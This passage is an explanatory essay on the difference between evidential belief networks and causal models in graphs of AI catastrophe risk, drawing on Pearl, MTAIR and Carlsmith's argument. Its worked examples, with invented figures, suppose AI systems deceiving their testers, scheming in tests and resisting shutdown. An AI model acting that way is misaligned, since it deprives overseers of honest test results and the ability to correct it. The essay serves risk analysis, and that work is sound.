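# Belief networks of arguments and causal models of AI catastrophe

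## What an arrow means in a belief network and in a causal model

People who try to estimate the risk of a catastrophe from artificial intelligence (AI) often draw their reasoning as a graph. Boxes hold claims or events, arrows connect them, and the author assigns probabilities to calculate how likely the last box is, which might read "AI causes a catastrophe this century". These graphs use the mathematics of Bayesian networks, which researchers developed in the early 1980s so that computers could reason from uncertain evidence, for example in diagnosis. An author can apply that mathematics correctly without deciding what the arrows mean.

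An arrow from "AI systems deceive their testers" to "alignment is hard" can represent either evidence or a mechanism. Alignment here means getting a system to pursue the goals its developers intend. If the arrow represents evidence, learning that systems deceive their testers should make people more confident that alignment is hard. If it represents a mechanism, deception makes alignment harder because developers without honest test results can't tell which of their methods work. The same probabilities can fit both readings, but the readings differ on what would happen if a developer found a way to stop the deception. Alignment would become easier under the mechanism reading, whereas under the evidence reading it would stay as hard as before and testers would lose a warning sign. Authors do not always say which reading they mean, although the MTAIR project (Modeling Transformative AI Risks),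 which maps arguments about AI risk, states that its arrows are not causal.

### Nodes, arrows and probability tables

The boxes in such a graph are its nodes. Each node is a variable, which can take one of several values; a claim is a variable with the values true and false. If an arrow runs from X to Y, then X is a parent of Y, and any node reachable from X by following arrows forward is a descendant of X. The graph is acyclic if no path along the arrows returns to its starting node.

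The probabilities in the graph are credences, that is, degrees of belief in a proposition on a scale from 0 to 1. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, did much of the founding work on these networks, and Pearl's *Introduction to Probabilities, Graphs, and Causal Models* (2009) takes probabilities in just this sense. Every node has a probability table, which lists how probable each of its values is for each combination of values of its parents. A node without parents needs only one row. An acyclic graph with a table for every node is a Bayesian network, and multiplying the right entries gives the probability of any complete state of affairs:

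P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | parents of x₁) × … × P(xₙ | parents of xₙ)

The upright bar means "given". This formula, called the factorisation, rests on a rule that holds for all probabilities. With the variables in any order, their joint probability is the product of the probability of each one given all those before it. In the network, each variable needs only its parents, because the other earlier variables add no information once the parents are known. A full description of ten true-or-false claims takes 1,023 separate numbers, but 35 are enough if no claim has more than two parents.

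Pearl's method for building a belief network starts by putting the variables in some order. Each variable then receives arrows from a smallest set of earlier variables that, once known, makes the other earlier ones irrelevant to it. The method works for any order, including one that runs against time or against cause and effect, so an arrow in the network need not point from a cause to its effect.

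### Chain, common cause, common effect

A missing arrow in a Bayesian network is a claim of independence, and much of the network's content lies in these claims. In Pearl's standard five-variable example, the season influences whether it rains and whether a garden sprinkler is on, rain and the sprinkler both wet the pavement, and wet pavement is slippery. This graph contains all three patterns that make up larger graphs.

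Rain → wet → slippery is a chain. Learning that it rained makes a slippery pavement more probable, unless one already knows that the pavement is wet. The season is a common cause of rain and sprinkler use. Someone who sees the sprinkler running may infer a dry season and therefore less rain, but the sprinkler gives no further information about rain if they already know the season. In both patterns, the outer variables depend on each other until one learns the value of the middle variable, which makes them independent.

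A common effect works the opposite way. Within a given season, rain and the sprinkler are independent, but they become dependent once somebody finds the pavement wet, because ruling out the sprinkler then makes rain more likely. Suppose a machine stops if and only if it has at least one of two independent faults, each with probability 0.1. The machine stops with probability 0.19. Given that it has stopped, the probability of the first fault is 0.1/0.19, or about 0.53. If a mechanic then finds the second fault, the probability of the first falls back to 0.1, because the second is enough to explain the stoppage. Researchers in AI call this explaining away, and statisticians know it as Berkson's paradox. Pearl gives the example of a graduate school that admits students for either high grades or musical talent. Among its students, the two occur together less often than they would by chance, even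 if they are unrelated in the general population.

Chain and common cause imply the same independence, and this makes trouble for anybody who hopes to read causes off a table of probabilities.

### The barometer and the storm

Suppose that on each of 1,000 days, an observer at a weather station recorded the air pressure, the reading of a cheap barometer that is sometimes wrong, and whether a storm followed. The figures are invented to give round numbers.

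| Air pressure | Barometer reading | Days | Days with a storm |
|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | 225 | 144 |
| low | high | 25 | 16 |
| high | low | 75 | 6 |
| high | high | 675 | 54 |

This example leaves out the pressure column for now. The barometer read low on 300 days, and a storm followed on 150 of them. It read high on 700 days, and a storm followed on 70 of them. A network with the arrow barometer → storm needs three probabilities: 0.3 for a low reading, 0.5 for a storm given a low reading, and 0.1 for a storm given a high reading. The probability of a low reading followed by a storm is 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15.

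The arrow can also point from storm to barometer. Storms came on 220 days, so this network starts with a storm probability of 0.22. Its table for the barometer gives the probability of a low reading as 150/220, about 0.68, with a storm and 150/780, about 0.19, without one. The probability of a storm and a low reading together is 0.22 × 0.68, which is 0.15 again, and the other three combinations also agree, so both networks describe the records perfectly. *Generative Flow Networks* (2025), a thesis that uses weather and a barometer as its introductory example, also observes that the two variables clearly depend on each other and that an arrow in either direction can express this.

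Bringing the pressure back in does not settle the matter. On days of low pressure a storm followed in 64% of cases whether the barometer read low (144 of 225) or high (16 of 25), and on days of high pressure in 8% of cases, again whatever the reading. Barometer and storm are therefore independent given the pressure. Three graphs imply exactly this:

- barometer ← pressure → storm
- barometer → pressure → storm
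- barometer ← pressure ← storm

Graphs that imply the same independences are Markov equivalent, and any probabilities that fit one of them fit the others. *Interventional Experiment Design for Causal Structure Learning* (2019) sets out a simple test for equivalence, which Thomas Verma and Pearl published in 1990. Two graphs are equivalent if they join the same pairs of nodes, ignoring arrowheads, and have the same v-structures. A v-structure is a place where arrows from two unlinked nodes meet at a third. The three graphs above join the same pairs and have no v-structure, so they are equivalent. The fourth possibility, barometer → pressure ← storm, has a v-structure. It implies that reading and storm are independent when the pressure is unknown, and the records rule that out.

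More records would not help to choose among the three graphs, because even knowing the exact probabilities would not settle the choice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018), knowing which variables come earlier in time can be enough to fix the graph, provided that no common cause is missing from it and a few technical conditions hold. For continuous quantities, assumptions about the shape of the relationships and the random noise can sometimes fix it too. For variables with a few discrete values and no such assumptions, the choice can be narrowed only to a class of equivalent graphs. This is a problem for graphs of AI risk, because their nodes are mostly true-or-false claims, and "alignment is hard" has no date that would put it before or after the deception of a tester.

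### Setting a variable from outside

A causal Bayesian network is a Bayesian network in which each arrow also means that the variable at its tail is a direct cause of the variable at its head, so that changing the first would change the second. "Direct" is relative to the variables in the graph, so a direct cause may become an indirect one if somebody adds a step in between. By the convention that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy follows, a missing arrow between two variables means that neither is a direct cause of the other, and the graph is taken to include every common cause of any two of its variables. Neither of the two-node weather graphs meets that standard, since both leave out the pressure.

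To express the effect of an action, Pearl introduced the do-operator. P(storm | low reading) is the probability of a storm for somebody who looks at the barometer and sees a low reading. P(storm | do(low reading)) is the probability of a storm when somebody takes hold of the needle and bends it to "low". Pearl defines a causal Bayesian network by what must happen under every such intervention. The variable takes the value that the intervener chose, with certainty, whatever its usual causes are doing. All other variables keep their probability tables, and the resulting probabilities still fit the graph. From this follows the truncated factorisation:

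P(x₁, …, xₙ | do(X = x)) = the product of P(xᵢ | parents of xᵢ) over all variables except X

with X equal to x wherever it appears as a parent; states of affairs in which X has some other value get probability zero. In practice one deletes the table of the variable that somebody sets, keeps the others, and multiplies. On the graph this amounts to erasing the arrows that point into that variable. *Causal Campbell-Goodhart's law and Reinforcement Learning* (2020) has a dog do the setting: in its model the pressure drives both barometer and weather, and once the dog touches the barometer, nobody can infer anything about the pressure from the reading.

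Both probabilities are easy to work out for the weather station if the true causal graph is barometer ← pressure → storm. In the graph's tables, the probability of low pressure is 0.25. The probability of a storm is 0.64 under low pressure and 0.08 under high pressure, and the probability of a low barometer reading is 0.9 under low pressure and 0.1 under high pressure.

Start with the observer. Of the 300 days with a low reading, 225 had low pressure, so a low reading raises the probability of low pressure from 0.25 to 0.75:

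P(storm | low reading) = 0.75 × 0.64 + 0.25 × 0.08 = 0.50

For the person who bends the needle, the barometer's own table drops out, and with it any inference from the reading back to the pressure. Low pressure stays at 0.25:

P(storm | do(low reading)) = 0.25 × 0.64 + 0.75 × 0.08 = 0.22

This is the ordinary rate of storms. Both calculations use the same figures for storms under low and high pressure, so the whole gap between 0.50 and 0.22 comes from the probability of low pressure. *Learning and Testing Causal Models with Interventions* (2018) notes that changing the pressure changes the probabilities for the needle, but moving the needle does not change those for the pressure. This is because the arrow points from the pressure to the barometer.

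The answer depends on which of the equivalent graphs is used. If the true causal graph were the chain barometer → pressure → storm, bending the needle would change the pressure, and the truncated factorisation would give 0.50. The chain storm → pressure → barometer gives 0.22. Meteorologists reject both chains because of what they know about physics, since the 1,000 days of records cannot rule either out. In *A Primer on Causal Analysis*, Lattimore and Ong (2018) conclude that the truncated factorisation is not valid for ordinary Bayesian networks, because several networks fit the same probabilities and each may give a different result. They add that if causes are understood as what one can use to bring about effects, the formula defines a causal arrow. They also count how much an author commits to by calling a network causal. For three true-or-false variables that are all joined to one another,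 seven numbers describe the probabilities, and listing the outcomes of all possible interventions without a causal graph would take another thirty.

Someone has to justify that extra content, which rests on an assumption Pearl calls autonomy. Under this assumption, each table represents a separate mechanism, and it is possible to change one mechanism without disturbing the rest. Bending a barometer's needle, for instance, clearly doesn't affect how low pressure brings storms. The assumption is less secure in human affairs. In Pearl's example, a government fixes a price and consumers hoard because they fear shortages, so the intervention on the price also changes how people buy.

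It can also be unclear which real action an intervention stands for. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald, 2025) illustrates this with a dialogue. Omar has measured two quantities, A and B, and cannot tell which causes the other. Sofia is sure that A causes B, and predicts that if he sets B to 5, A will go on varying as before. He does something that makes B equal 5, and A turns out to be fixed at 1. She replies that he must have intervened on A as well, and tells him to try again until the result agrees with her. Under that rule no experiment could refute her, and the paper proves that under such a circular reading every causal network that fits the observed probabilities passes the test. To avoid this, one must state beforehand which action counts as the intervention. "Bend the needle" is specific enough. "Reduce deception", as an intervention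 in a graph of AI risk, is not yet specific enough, since a developer might punish deceptive answers in training, hide the tests better, or train the system in some other way, and each of these could disturb different parts of the graph.

### Reasoning against the arrows

People can still reason against the direction of the arrows. In the weather graph the arrow runs from pressure to storm, yet learning of a storm raises the probability that the pressure was low from 0.25 to 160/220, about 0.73, and a low reading as well raises it to 144/150, or 0.96. *QUITE* (Schrader, Lange and colleagues, 2024), a collection of test questions on Bayesian networks, sorts its questions by the direction of reasoning: causal reasoning goes from an observed cause to its effect, evidential reasoning from an observed effect to its cause, and explaining away from an effect and one of its causes to another cause.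 A single network can be used for all three kinds of reasoning.

Arrows from cause to effect are often more convenient even for someone who only wants to weigh evidence. Pearl imagines a householder whose burglar alarm goes off at night. The alarm sounds in 95% of attempted burglaries and on 1% of other nights, and burglars try a given house on one night in ten thousand. One can look up or estimate these figures, and Bayes's rule then gives the probability of a burglary, given the alarm, as just under 1%, which hardly anybody could have guessed directly. The cause-to-effect order also tends to keep the graph small. If one builds the weather network in the order barometer, storm, pressure, Pearl's recipe produces an arrow from barometer to storm and arrows from both to pressure. This network needs seven numbers where the causal order needs five, and its graph no longer shows that the reading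 and the storm are independent given the pressure.

So many people built their networks in causal order that the literature conflated the two readings of the arrow early on. Pearl coined the name "Bayesian network" in 1985, partly to stress that the inputs are subjective judgements and that causal and evidential reasoning differ. But his survey of the field, *Graphical Models for Probabilistic and Causal Reasoning*, defined the links of such a network as "causal influences among the variables". For years, "belief network" was another name for any Bayesian network, causal or not. From here on, it means only a Bayesian network, or an informal graph of an argument, whose arrows mean only that one claim bears on the credence in another. An arrow from a piece of evidence to the claim it favours is a support arrow. A causal model is a network with causal arrows, which run from a cause to its direct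 effect.

Suppose an analyst thinks hard alignment causes systems to deceive their testers, so she draws a causal arrow from "alignment is hard" to "systems deceive their testers". She gives hard alignment a credence of 0.5, and deception a probability of 0.6 if alignment is hard and 0.2 if it is not. If she learns that systems do deceive their testers, she should raise her credence in hard alignment to 0.30/0.40, or 0.75. If she learns that they do not, she should lower it to 0.20/0.60, or about 0.33. A colleague with the same opinions draws a belief network instead, with a support arrow from deception to hard alignment. His tables give deception a probability of 0.4, and hard alignment a probability of 0.75 if systems deceive and 0.33 if they do not. The two arrows point in opposite directions, but the graphs give the same credences. A policymaker then mistakes the colleague's arrow for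 a causal one and concludes that a programme to eliminate deception would lower the probability of hard alignment to 0.33. In the analyst's causal model, that probability would stay at 0.5, because deception is an effect of hard alignment and not a cause of it.

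## The kinds of relation drawn as arrows in AI risk graphs

A graph of AI risk can also contain arrows that represent neither support nor causation. Some authors draw an arrow from human evolution to the speed of AI progress because they treat evolution as a precedent. Others draw an arrow from "people permanently lose control" to "catastrophe" because they count such a loss as a catastrophe. Arrows also join successive premises of an argument, or lead from several estimates to their average. All of these look the same on a diagram, partly because the people who developed such diagrams wanted an arrow that could stand for any of them.

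### Arrows that stand for relevance

Ronald Howard, a decision analyst at Stanford University, and his colleague James Matheson popularised the influence diagram, a graph whose nodes stand for decisions, uncertain quantities and objectives. Howard's *Knowledge Maps* (1989) used these diagrams to record what a person or group knows, first on paper and eventually in a computer. An arrow in such a map means that knowledge of one thing is relevant to knowledge of another. Howard came to prefer the name "relevance diagram" because the first thing need not influence the second.

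Relevance works in both directions, as with the barometer and the storm, so the arrowhead shows only the order in which somebody chose to state the probabilities. People often choose the order in which they reason. Neil, Fenton and Nielson (2000), in *Building large-scale Bayesian networks*, describe somebody who puts a hand through an open window to judge the temperature. The outside air makes the hand cold, but the person infers the temperature from the hand, so an arrow from "cold hand" to "temperature outside" feels natural. Neil and colleagues instead draw the arrow in the causal direction, from temperature to hand, and warn that a large network needs one uniform interpretation of its arrows to be meaningful.

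The MTAIR project drew its map in Analytica, a commercial program for building influence diagrams. *What is an influence diagram?*, by Analytica's creator Max Henrion, defines an arrow from A to B much as Howard did, as meaning that knowing A would directly affect our belief about B. The arrow "may, but need not, imply a causal relation". Analytica's *Glossary* sounds more causal, saying that the first node "affects (influences)" the second and serves as an input to it. In Analytica's examples, earnings are revenues minus costs by accounting, while the fuel a car burns depends causally on the miles driven. The program does not distinguish between these cases. When a user types one variable into another's formula, the program redraws the arrows to match, so in practice an arrow means that the first variable appears in the second one's formula.

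### Six relations and how to test for them

Neil and colleagues built networks to assess the safety of software, and noticed that experts often got stuck on which way an arrow should point. After analysing dozens of networks, they identified five recurring patterns, which they call idioms. Although they define a Bayesian network as a causal graph, they report that one of the most common patterns "is not causal at all". They found the five idioms sufficient for every network they had seen in software assessment, but do not claim that the list is complete for other fields. AI risk graphs need at least one more idiom, for premises in a chain.

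| Relation | Example | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Cause to effect | Companies race each other → they shorten safety testing | Would a named action on the first change the second, where the two are separate facts? |
| Evidence to hypothesis | Systems deceive their testers → alignment is hard | Would faking or hiding the first leave the second as it was? |
| Analogy or base rate to estimate | Human evolution → speed of AI takeoff | Does the arrow lose its force if the two cases turn out to be unlike? |
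| Part to whole, or definition | People permanently lose control → catastrophe | Would it misuse the words to accept the first and deny the second? |
| Premise to next premise | Companies build advanced AI → the AI seeks power | Does the author give the second probability only for the case where the first claim is true? |
| Estimate to weighted average | One model's estimate → overall estimate | Do the boxes hold somebody's probabilities, joined by a weight that somebody chose? |

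The test for a causal arrow needs a specific action, as Omar and Sofia's dispute illustrated. For example, companies could agree to delay their releases. If they then tested for longer, the race had been a cause of the short tests. Neil and colleagues apply the same standard to their cause–consequence idiom, in which changing a cause must change its consequence in some observable way. They do not give the process between cause and consequence its own node. When programmers turn a specification into software, for example, the probability table represents all of the programmers' work.

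Changing the evidence for a claim does not change whether the claim is true. A company could delete every record of deceptive answers without making alignment any easier. In the measurement idiom of Neil and colleagues, the true value and the accuracy of the measurement each have an arrow into the estimate. A support arrow would run the other way, from the estimate to the true value. In their example, software testers who find few defects may have a good product or may have tested it badly. Similarly, someone who finds few cases of deception in an AI system may have an honest system or may have tested it badly. A single support arrow from "no deception found" to "the system is honest" leaves out the second possibility.

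Some arrows combine evidence with causation. *Context and Theoretical Foundations*, a thesis chapter on modelling AI risk, reproduces estimates that McCaslin and colleagues collected from experts for a 2024 working paper. The experts put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 at 31.6% if a warning event they call "administrative disempowerment" happens by 2030, and at 14.3% if it does not. Such an event would be evidence that AI systems are powerful and badly controlled. It might also increase the danger by weakening governments, or reduce it by frightening them into acting. The gap between the two percentages combines the evidence with these causal effects, so a government can't use it to estimate how much preventing the event would reduce the risk.

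An arrow can also represent an analogy, which connects two cases by their similarity rather than by a mechanism or a measurement. Human evolution enters debates about AI takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to far more capable systems, because it is the one known case in which general intelligence arose. If a modest change to an ape's brain brought a huge gain in ability, perhaps a modest change to an AI system could do the same. The arrow depends on whether brains and AI systems improve in similar ways, not on the fact that evolution produced the people who build AI. In the induction idiom of Neil and colleagues, which they describe as containing no causal reasoning, past cases inform an estimate for a whole population, and that estimate informs the forecast for a new case. A separate node records how far the new case differs from the old ones. If it differs greatly, the forecast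 may have to spread its probability evenly over all outcomes, as though there were no past cases. Leaving this node out of an argument from evolution means assuming that the two cases are alike.

Arrows that express definitions are easy to mistake for causal arrows because they also pass the test of intervention. If "catastrophe" means "extinction or a permanent loss of control", then preventing a permanent loss of control prevents that kind of catastrophe. But the loss is itself the catastrophe and does not cause a further event, so no experiment could show the arrow to be wrong. People who reject the arrow disagree about what the word should cover. The test for definitions should therefore come before the test for causes. Neil and colleagues give the example of velocity, which is distance divided by time. Nobody can change an object's velocity while holding both distance and time fixed.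 Similarly, no policy can affect "catastrophe" without affecting one of its parts.

Defined nodes can still be worth adding because they shrink the probability tables. Suppose test results depend on a product's safety, its complexity and the testers' competence, and each variable has four values. The table for the results then has 4⁴ = 256 entries. Neil and colleagues combine competence and complexity into a new node, "testing quality", which leaves two tables of 4³ = 64 entries each, or 128 in all (they give the total as 64). This works only if bad testers and a complex product have interchangeable effects on the results. Testing quality is just a name for the combination, so it can be improved only by changing the testers' competence or the product's complexity.

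In a chain of premises, an arrow means "given that". The thesis chapter sets out Joseph Carlsmith's argument about power-seeking AI as a chain of six premises, each with a probability conditional on the ones before. Multiplying the six probabilities gives the probability that all the premises are true. A Bayesian network of the same premises needs more numbers because it must also cover the cases where earlier premises are false. It needs eleven if each premise depends only on the one before it (one for the first premise and two for each of the others), and 63 if no independence is assumed. The chain's six probabilities therefore don't give the probability of a catastrophe that happens even though one of the premises is false.

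An arrow in the chain can connect two unrelated claims. Suppose an author gives "companies build advanced AI" a probability of 0.6, and "alignment is hard" a probability of 0.5 given that they build it. If the author would give 0.5 whether or not companies build it, the premises are independent, and a Bayesian network would have no arrow between them. They would still be next to each other in the chain, and reversing their order, to 0.5 and then 0.6, would give the same product of 0.3.

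The last relation in the table holds between numbers. MTAIR's version of Carlsmith's model treats its result as an "inside view", an estimate from a detailed account of how events might unfold, and combines it with an "outside view" based on more general considerations. If the inside view gives catastrophe a probability of 0.10, the outside view gives 0.02, and the weights are 0.7 and 0.3, the overall estimate is 0.7 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.02 = 0.076. Giving the outside view more weight would lower this estimate but would not change the risk itself.

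Two estimates can also be combined with the reconciliation idiom of Neil and colleagues, which adds a node that is true only if two models give the same value for the variable they both estimate. Setting this node to true discards every case in which the models disagree. With the same two estimates, 10% and 2%, both models give "catastrophe" with probability 0.10 × 0.02 = 0.002 and "no catastrophe" with probability 0.90 × 0.98 = 0.882. The combined probability of catastrophe is 0.002/0.884, or about 0.2%, compared with 7.6% for the average. The result is so low because reconciliation treats two low estimates as independent pieces of evidence that reinforce each other. That may suit two separate tests of a machine, but it is hard to defend for the opinions of two people who have read the same papers.

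### How Argdown marks support

Some notations avoid part of this ambiguity because they cover only arguments. Argdown is a way of writing out a debate in a plain text file, from which software can draw a map. According to Argdown's *The Syntax*, a statement claims that something is true, while an argument has premises, a conclusion and an inference from the one to the other. A plus sign on an indented line marks support for the claim above it, and a minus sign marks an attack:

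```
Alignment is hard.
  + Systems deceive their testers.
  - Developers have corrected such behaviour before.
```

Argdown's *Elements of an argument map* lists the relations that arrows can express. A green arrow means support or entailment, a red one means an attack, a contrary or a contradiction, and a purple one means an undercut, which disputes the step from the premises to the conclusion. Replying that the testers had told the systems to deceive them undercuts the argument from deception, since the reply leaves open whether alignment is hard. Between two statements, a green arrow means entailment in Argdown's strict mode and only support in its loose mode. The example above needs the loose mode because deception does not entail that alignment is hard.

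None of these relations means "causes", though the AMTAIR project, which automates the building of AI risk models, also uses the plus sign to list rain and a sprinkler as causes of wet grass. The two uses are easy to confuse because a cause can be a reason to expect its effect. Knowing that it rained, for example, is a good reason to think the grass is wet. But inferring from the rain that the grass is wet does not support the same further conclusions as looking at the grass.

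### Why causal and evidential rules do not chain freely

Pearl (1988), in *Embracing Causality in Default Reasoning*, draws this distinction for default rules, which are rules of thumb that people apply unless something speaks against them. He divides nearly all of them into rules that lead people to expect something, such as "fire causes smoke", and rules that lead them to explain something, such as "smoke suggests fire". The conference version, *Embracing Causality in Formal Reasoning* (1987), shows what goes wrong when a program ignores the difference. If the sprinkler was on last night, the grass is wet. If the grass is wet, it probably rained. Both rules are sensible, but a program that chains them will conclude from the sprinkler that it rained, although the sprinkler accounts for the wet grass and gives no reason to think it rained.

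Pearl's remedy is to record whether each belief rests on observation or inference from evidence, or is only an expectation drawn from a cause. Causal rules apply to both kinds of belief but produce only expectations, while evidential rules apply only to beliefs that rest on evidence. Someone who finds the grass cold and shiny can therefore infer that it is wet, then infer that it rained and expect that walking on it will wet their shoes. Someone who knows only that the sprinkler was on can also expect wet shoes, but cannot infer that it rained.

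Adding exceptions to the rules does not work as well. In another of Pearl's examples, a child called Joe can read, which suggests that he is over seven. If people believe that Joe can read only because his father is a professor of English, they should not infer anything about his age. A programmer might therefore add "unless the father is a professor of English" to the rule. But if a test then shows that Joe reads as well as a ten-year-old, the exception would block the inference that he is over seven, even though the result supports it.

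Tests of AI systems can lead to the same error. Scheming means that a system covertly pursues its own aims while appearing to cooperate. Suppose testers put systems in a situation where they could scheme, and in half of the tests instruct them to do so. The instruction causes scheming, and scheming in a test is evidence of hidden goals. It does not follow that the instruction is evidence of hidden goals, because the testers would have given the same instruction to a harmless system.

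An example with invented figures shows how large the error can be. Suppose a system has hidden goals with probability 0.1, whether or not there is an instruction. Without an instruction, the system schemes with probability 0.5 if it has hidden goals and 0.02 if it doesn't. With an instruction, those probabilities are 0.95 and 0.90.

| What somebody knows about the test | Credence in hidden goals |
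|---|---|
| There was an instruction to scheme | 0.10 |
| The system schemed without an instruction | 0.74 |
| The system schemed after an instruction | 0.105 |
| The system schemed, but not whether there was an instruction | 0.15 |

An analyst who has seen only the tests without an instruction might draw a support arrow from scheming to hidden goals, with a probability of 0.74 if the system schemes and 0.05 if it does not. That is correct for those tests. The analyst then learns that instructions cause scheming and adds a causal arrow, making the graph instruction → scheming → hidden goals. Because an instruction brings about scheming in 90.5% of cases, anyone who reads the instruction and uses this graph will put the probability of hidden goals at about 0.67 before the system has done anything. The right answer is still 0.10. Scheming is a common effect of the instruction and the hidden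 goals, so both arrows should point into it. If the tester then sees scheming, the instruction accounts for most of it, which makes the scheming weaker evidence of hidden goals than it would be without an instruction.

How much a prompt explains scheming depends on the prompt's strength. Suppose a milder prompt urges the system to reach its goal at all costs, and the system then schemes with probability 0.6 if it has hidden goals and 0.1 if it does not. Scheming would raise the credence in hidden goals from 0.1 to 0.06/0.15, or 0.4, so a rule that discards every result obtained with a prompt would lose evidence. Pearl noticed the same problem with cars. A burnt-out starter is enough to explain why a car won't start, so the driver has no reason left to blame the battery, but old spark plugs are a weaker explanation, and the battery could still be at fault. He conceded that labels for two sorts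 of belief cannot measure this difference, and recommended Bayesian probabilities as the standard for checking simpler systems.

Similar mistakes arise with arrows that express neither causes nor evidence for causes. *Introduction to Probabilities, Graphs, and Causal Models* gives the example of a homeowner whose neighbour's roof gets wet whenever his own does. If he hoses his own roof, it would be silly to conclude that the neighbour's will get wet too. An AI risk graph might contain the true generalisation that when one company's system deceives its testers, rival systems usually do so as well. If the company trains a system to deceive as an experiment, that will not make its rivals' systems start deceiving. Pearl did not think his distinction was purely about causes. He argued that people expect certain abilities of a seven-year-old partly because their culture treats "a child of seven"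 as a category with those abilities attached.

Poole, Mackworth and Goebel (1998), in *Computational Intelligence*, describe two ways to combine reasoning from causes to effects with reasoning from effects to causes. A programmer can write rules in both directions and use one procedure for all of them, or write only rules from causes to effects and search for assumptions that would explain an observation. The second approach avoids the sprinkler problem because the program contains no rule from wet grass to rain. Rückschloß and Weitkämper (2026), in *How Rules Represent Causal Knowledge*, also read each rule of a program as a statement about causes. In their example, smoking makes people carry matches, so matches are a sign of smoking, just as a low barometer reading is a sign of low pressure. Many support arrows in AI risk graphs, such as the one from deception to hard alignment, would fit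 this scheme if reversed. The arrow from human evolution to AI takeoff would not, because neither explains the other.

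## Changing a belief and changing the world

Reversing a support arrow so that it runs from cause to effect can change what the graph implies about actions without changing any credence in it. Suppose, with invented figures, that an analyst has a credence of 0.4 that alignment is hard (H). She watches for AI systems resisting being switched off during a test, a warning sign (E) that she expects with probability 0.8 if alignment is hard and 0.2 if it is not. She puts the probability of catastrophe (C) at 0.3 if alignment is hard and 0.05 if it is not. Once she knows whether alignment is hard, seeing the sign would not change her probability of catastrophe.

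### A warning sign in two graphs

Before any test, the analyst's probability of catastrophe is 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.15. The sign has a probability of 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.44. If it appears, her credence in hard alignment rises to 0.32/0.44, or 0.727. If it does not, her credence falls to 0.08/0.56, or 0.143. The probability of catastrophe moves with it:

P(C | E) = 0.727 × 0.3 + 0.273 × 0.05 = 0.232

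P(C | no E) = 0.143 × 0.3 + 0.857 × 0.05 = 0.086

As an argument, the graph is E → H → C, because the sign is a reason to think that alignment is hard, which is a reason to expect a catastrophe. A graph of the mechanism would instead be E ← H → C, because hard alignment produces both the sign and the danger. The two graphs are Markov equivalent, so every number so far is the same in both.

If the developers train their systems to stay passive in this one test and change nothing else about them, they set E to false. In the argument graph, this removes no arrows because none point into E, and the new value passes through the tables to H and then to C. In the causal graph, it removes the arrow from H to E, so H keeps its credence of 0.4.

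| What happens | Argument graph, E → H → C | Causal graph, E ← H → C |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has run the test | 15% | 15% |
| The sign appears | 23.2% | 23.2% |
| The sign does not appear | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Developers suppress the sign | 8.6% | 15% |
| Somebody fakes the sign | 23.2% | 15% |

The training removes none of the risk, but a policymaker who read the argument graph as a causal one would conclude that it removes more than two fifths. The training also destroys the test's value as evidence about whether alignment is hard, because every system now passes either way.

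### What information and control are worth

Decision analysts distinguish the value of learning what a variable is from the value of setting it. In *Pearl Causality and the Value of Control*, Shachter and Heckerman (2016) define the value of clairvoyance as the most a decision-maker should pay to observe a variable before deciding, and the value of do as the most she should pay to set the variable to its best value.

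Valuing the warning sign requires a decision that it could affect. Suppose a catastrophe causes a loss of 100 units, and a government can buy a safeguard for 8 units that halves the probability of catastrophe whether or not alignment is hard. Without further information, the safeguard saves 7.5 units on average, so the government does not buy it. If the sign appears, the safeguard saves 11.6 units on average and is worth buying. If the sign does not appear, the safeguard saves only 4.3 units and is not worth buying. Learning whether the sign appears therefore gains the government 3.6 units, after paying for the safeguard, with probability 0.44, or about 1.6 units on average.

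| Variable | Value of learning it before deciding | Value of setting it to "false" |
|---|---|---|
| The warning sign | 1.6 | none |
| Alignment is hard | 2.8 | 10 |

Making alignment easy would cut the expected loss from 15 units to 5, so control of H is worth much more than knowledge of it. Suppressing the sign gains the government nothing, and it loses the 1.6 units if it would otherwise have observed the sign. Information can also change a credence and still be worthless. If the safeguard's price were 12 units, the government would never buy it. Seeing the sign would still raise the government's probability of catastrophe to 23.2%, but it would not change what the government did.

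Shachter and Heckerman give the example of a company that sees a sales forecast before it stocks its warehouse. The company would gain nothing by forcing the forecast to read "highest demand", because the forecast would then carry no information about real demand. But the company would pay for a more accurate forecast. Their "value of control" is how much a decision maker gains by choosing how a variable depends on its causes, which for a forecast means choosing its accuracy. In the AI example, a test that showed the sign if and only if alignment was hard would be worth 2.8 units, 1.2 more than the existing test's 1.6.

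Learning a variable's value sometimes has the same effect on the probability of an outcome as setting the variable to that value. Shachter and Heckerman prove that this is so if the variable has no causes in the graph, or if its causes affect the outcome only through it. "Alignment is hard" has no causes in the graph above, so learning that it is false and making it false both bring the probability of catastrophe to 5%. Income tax meets neither condition. Somebody is better off if she can choose to pay no tax, but if she learns that she will pay none, she has probably lost her job.

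Sensitivity charts tend to hide this difference. They rank a model's inputs by how far the final probability moves as each input goes from one extreme to the other. Suppose the analyst adds an emergency procedure that no company has adopted and that would cut the probability of catastrophe by a fifth. In a chart made from the argument graph, hard alignment has the longest bar, from 5% to 30%, followed by the warning sign, from 8.6% to 23.2%, and the procedure, from 12% to 15%. But the procedure is the only one of the three that anyone can simply adopt. In a chart of interventions in the causal graph, the warning sign's bar would have zero length.

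Some charts instead show what happens when the analyst's credences vary. Raising her credence that alignment is hard from 0.4 to 0.5 raises her probability of catastrophe from 15% to 17.5%. This helps her see which of her opinions deserve more research, but changing her mind does not make the systems safer or more dangerous.

### A warning that prompts a response

So far the sign has had no effects of its own. But a public warning might frighten governments into acting, which would add a causal path from the sign through the response to catastrophe. Suppose governments respond whenever the sign appears, and their response cuts the probability of catastrophe by 40%. The probability of catastrophe given the sign is then 0.6 × 23.2%, or 13.9%. Without the sign it is still 8.6%, and the overall probability is 10.9%.

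Someone who sees the sign should therefore still become more worried, even though the sign lowers the risk of catastrophe by prompting governments to respond. If developers suppress the sign, nobody responds, and the probability of catastrophe goes back up to 15%. If the sign always appeared, the probability would be 9%, provided that governments kept responding as they do to a genuine warning.

Whether the credence rises or falls depends on how strong the response is. If the response cut the risk by 70%, the probability of catastrophe given the warning would be 7%, so seeing the warning would lower the credence. A forecaster who says a warning would not change her estimate may think the warning has no bearing on the danger, or that the response would offset the danger it reveals. Hiding the warning would do harm only in the second case.

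### What it means to make alignment easy

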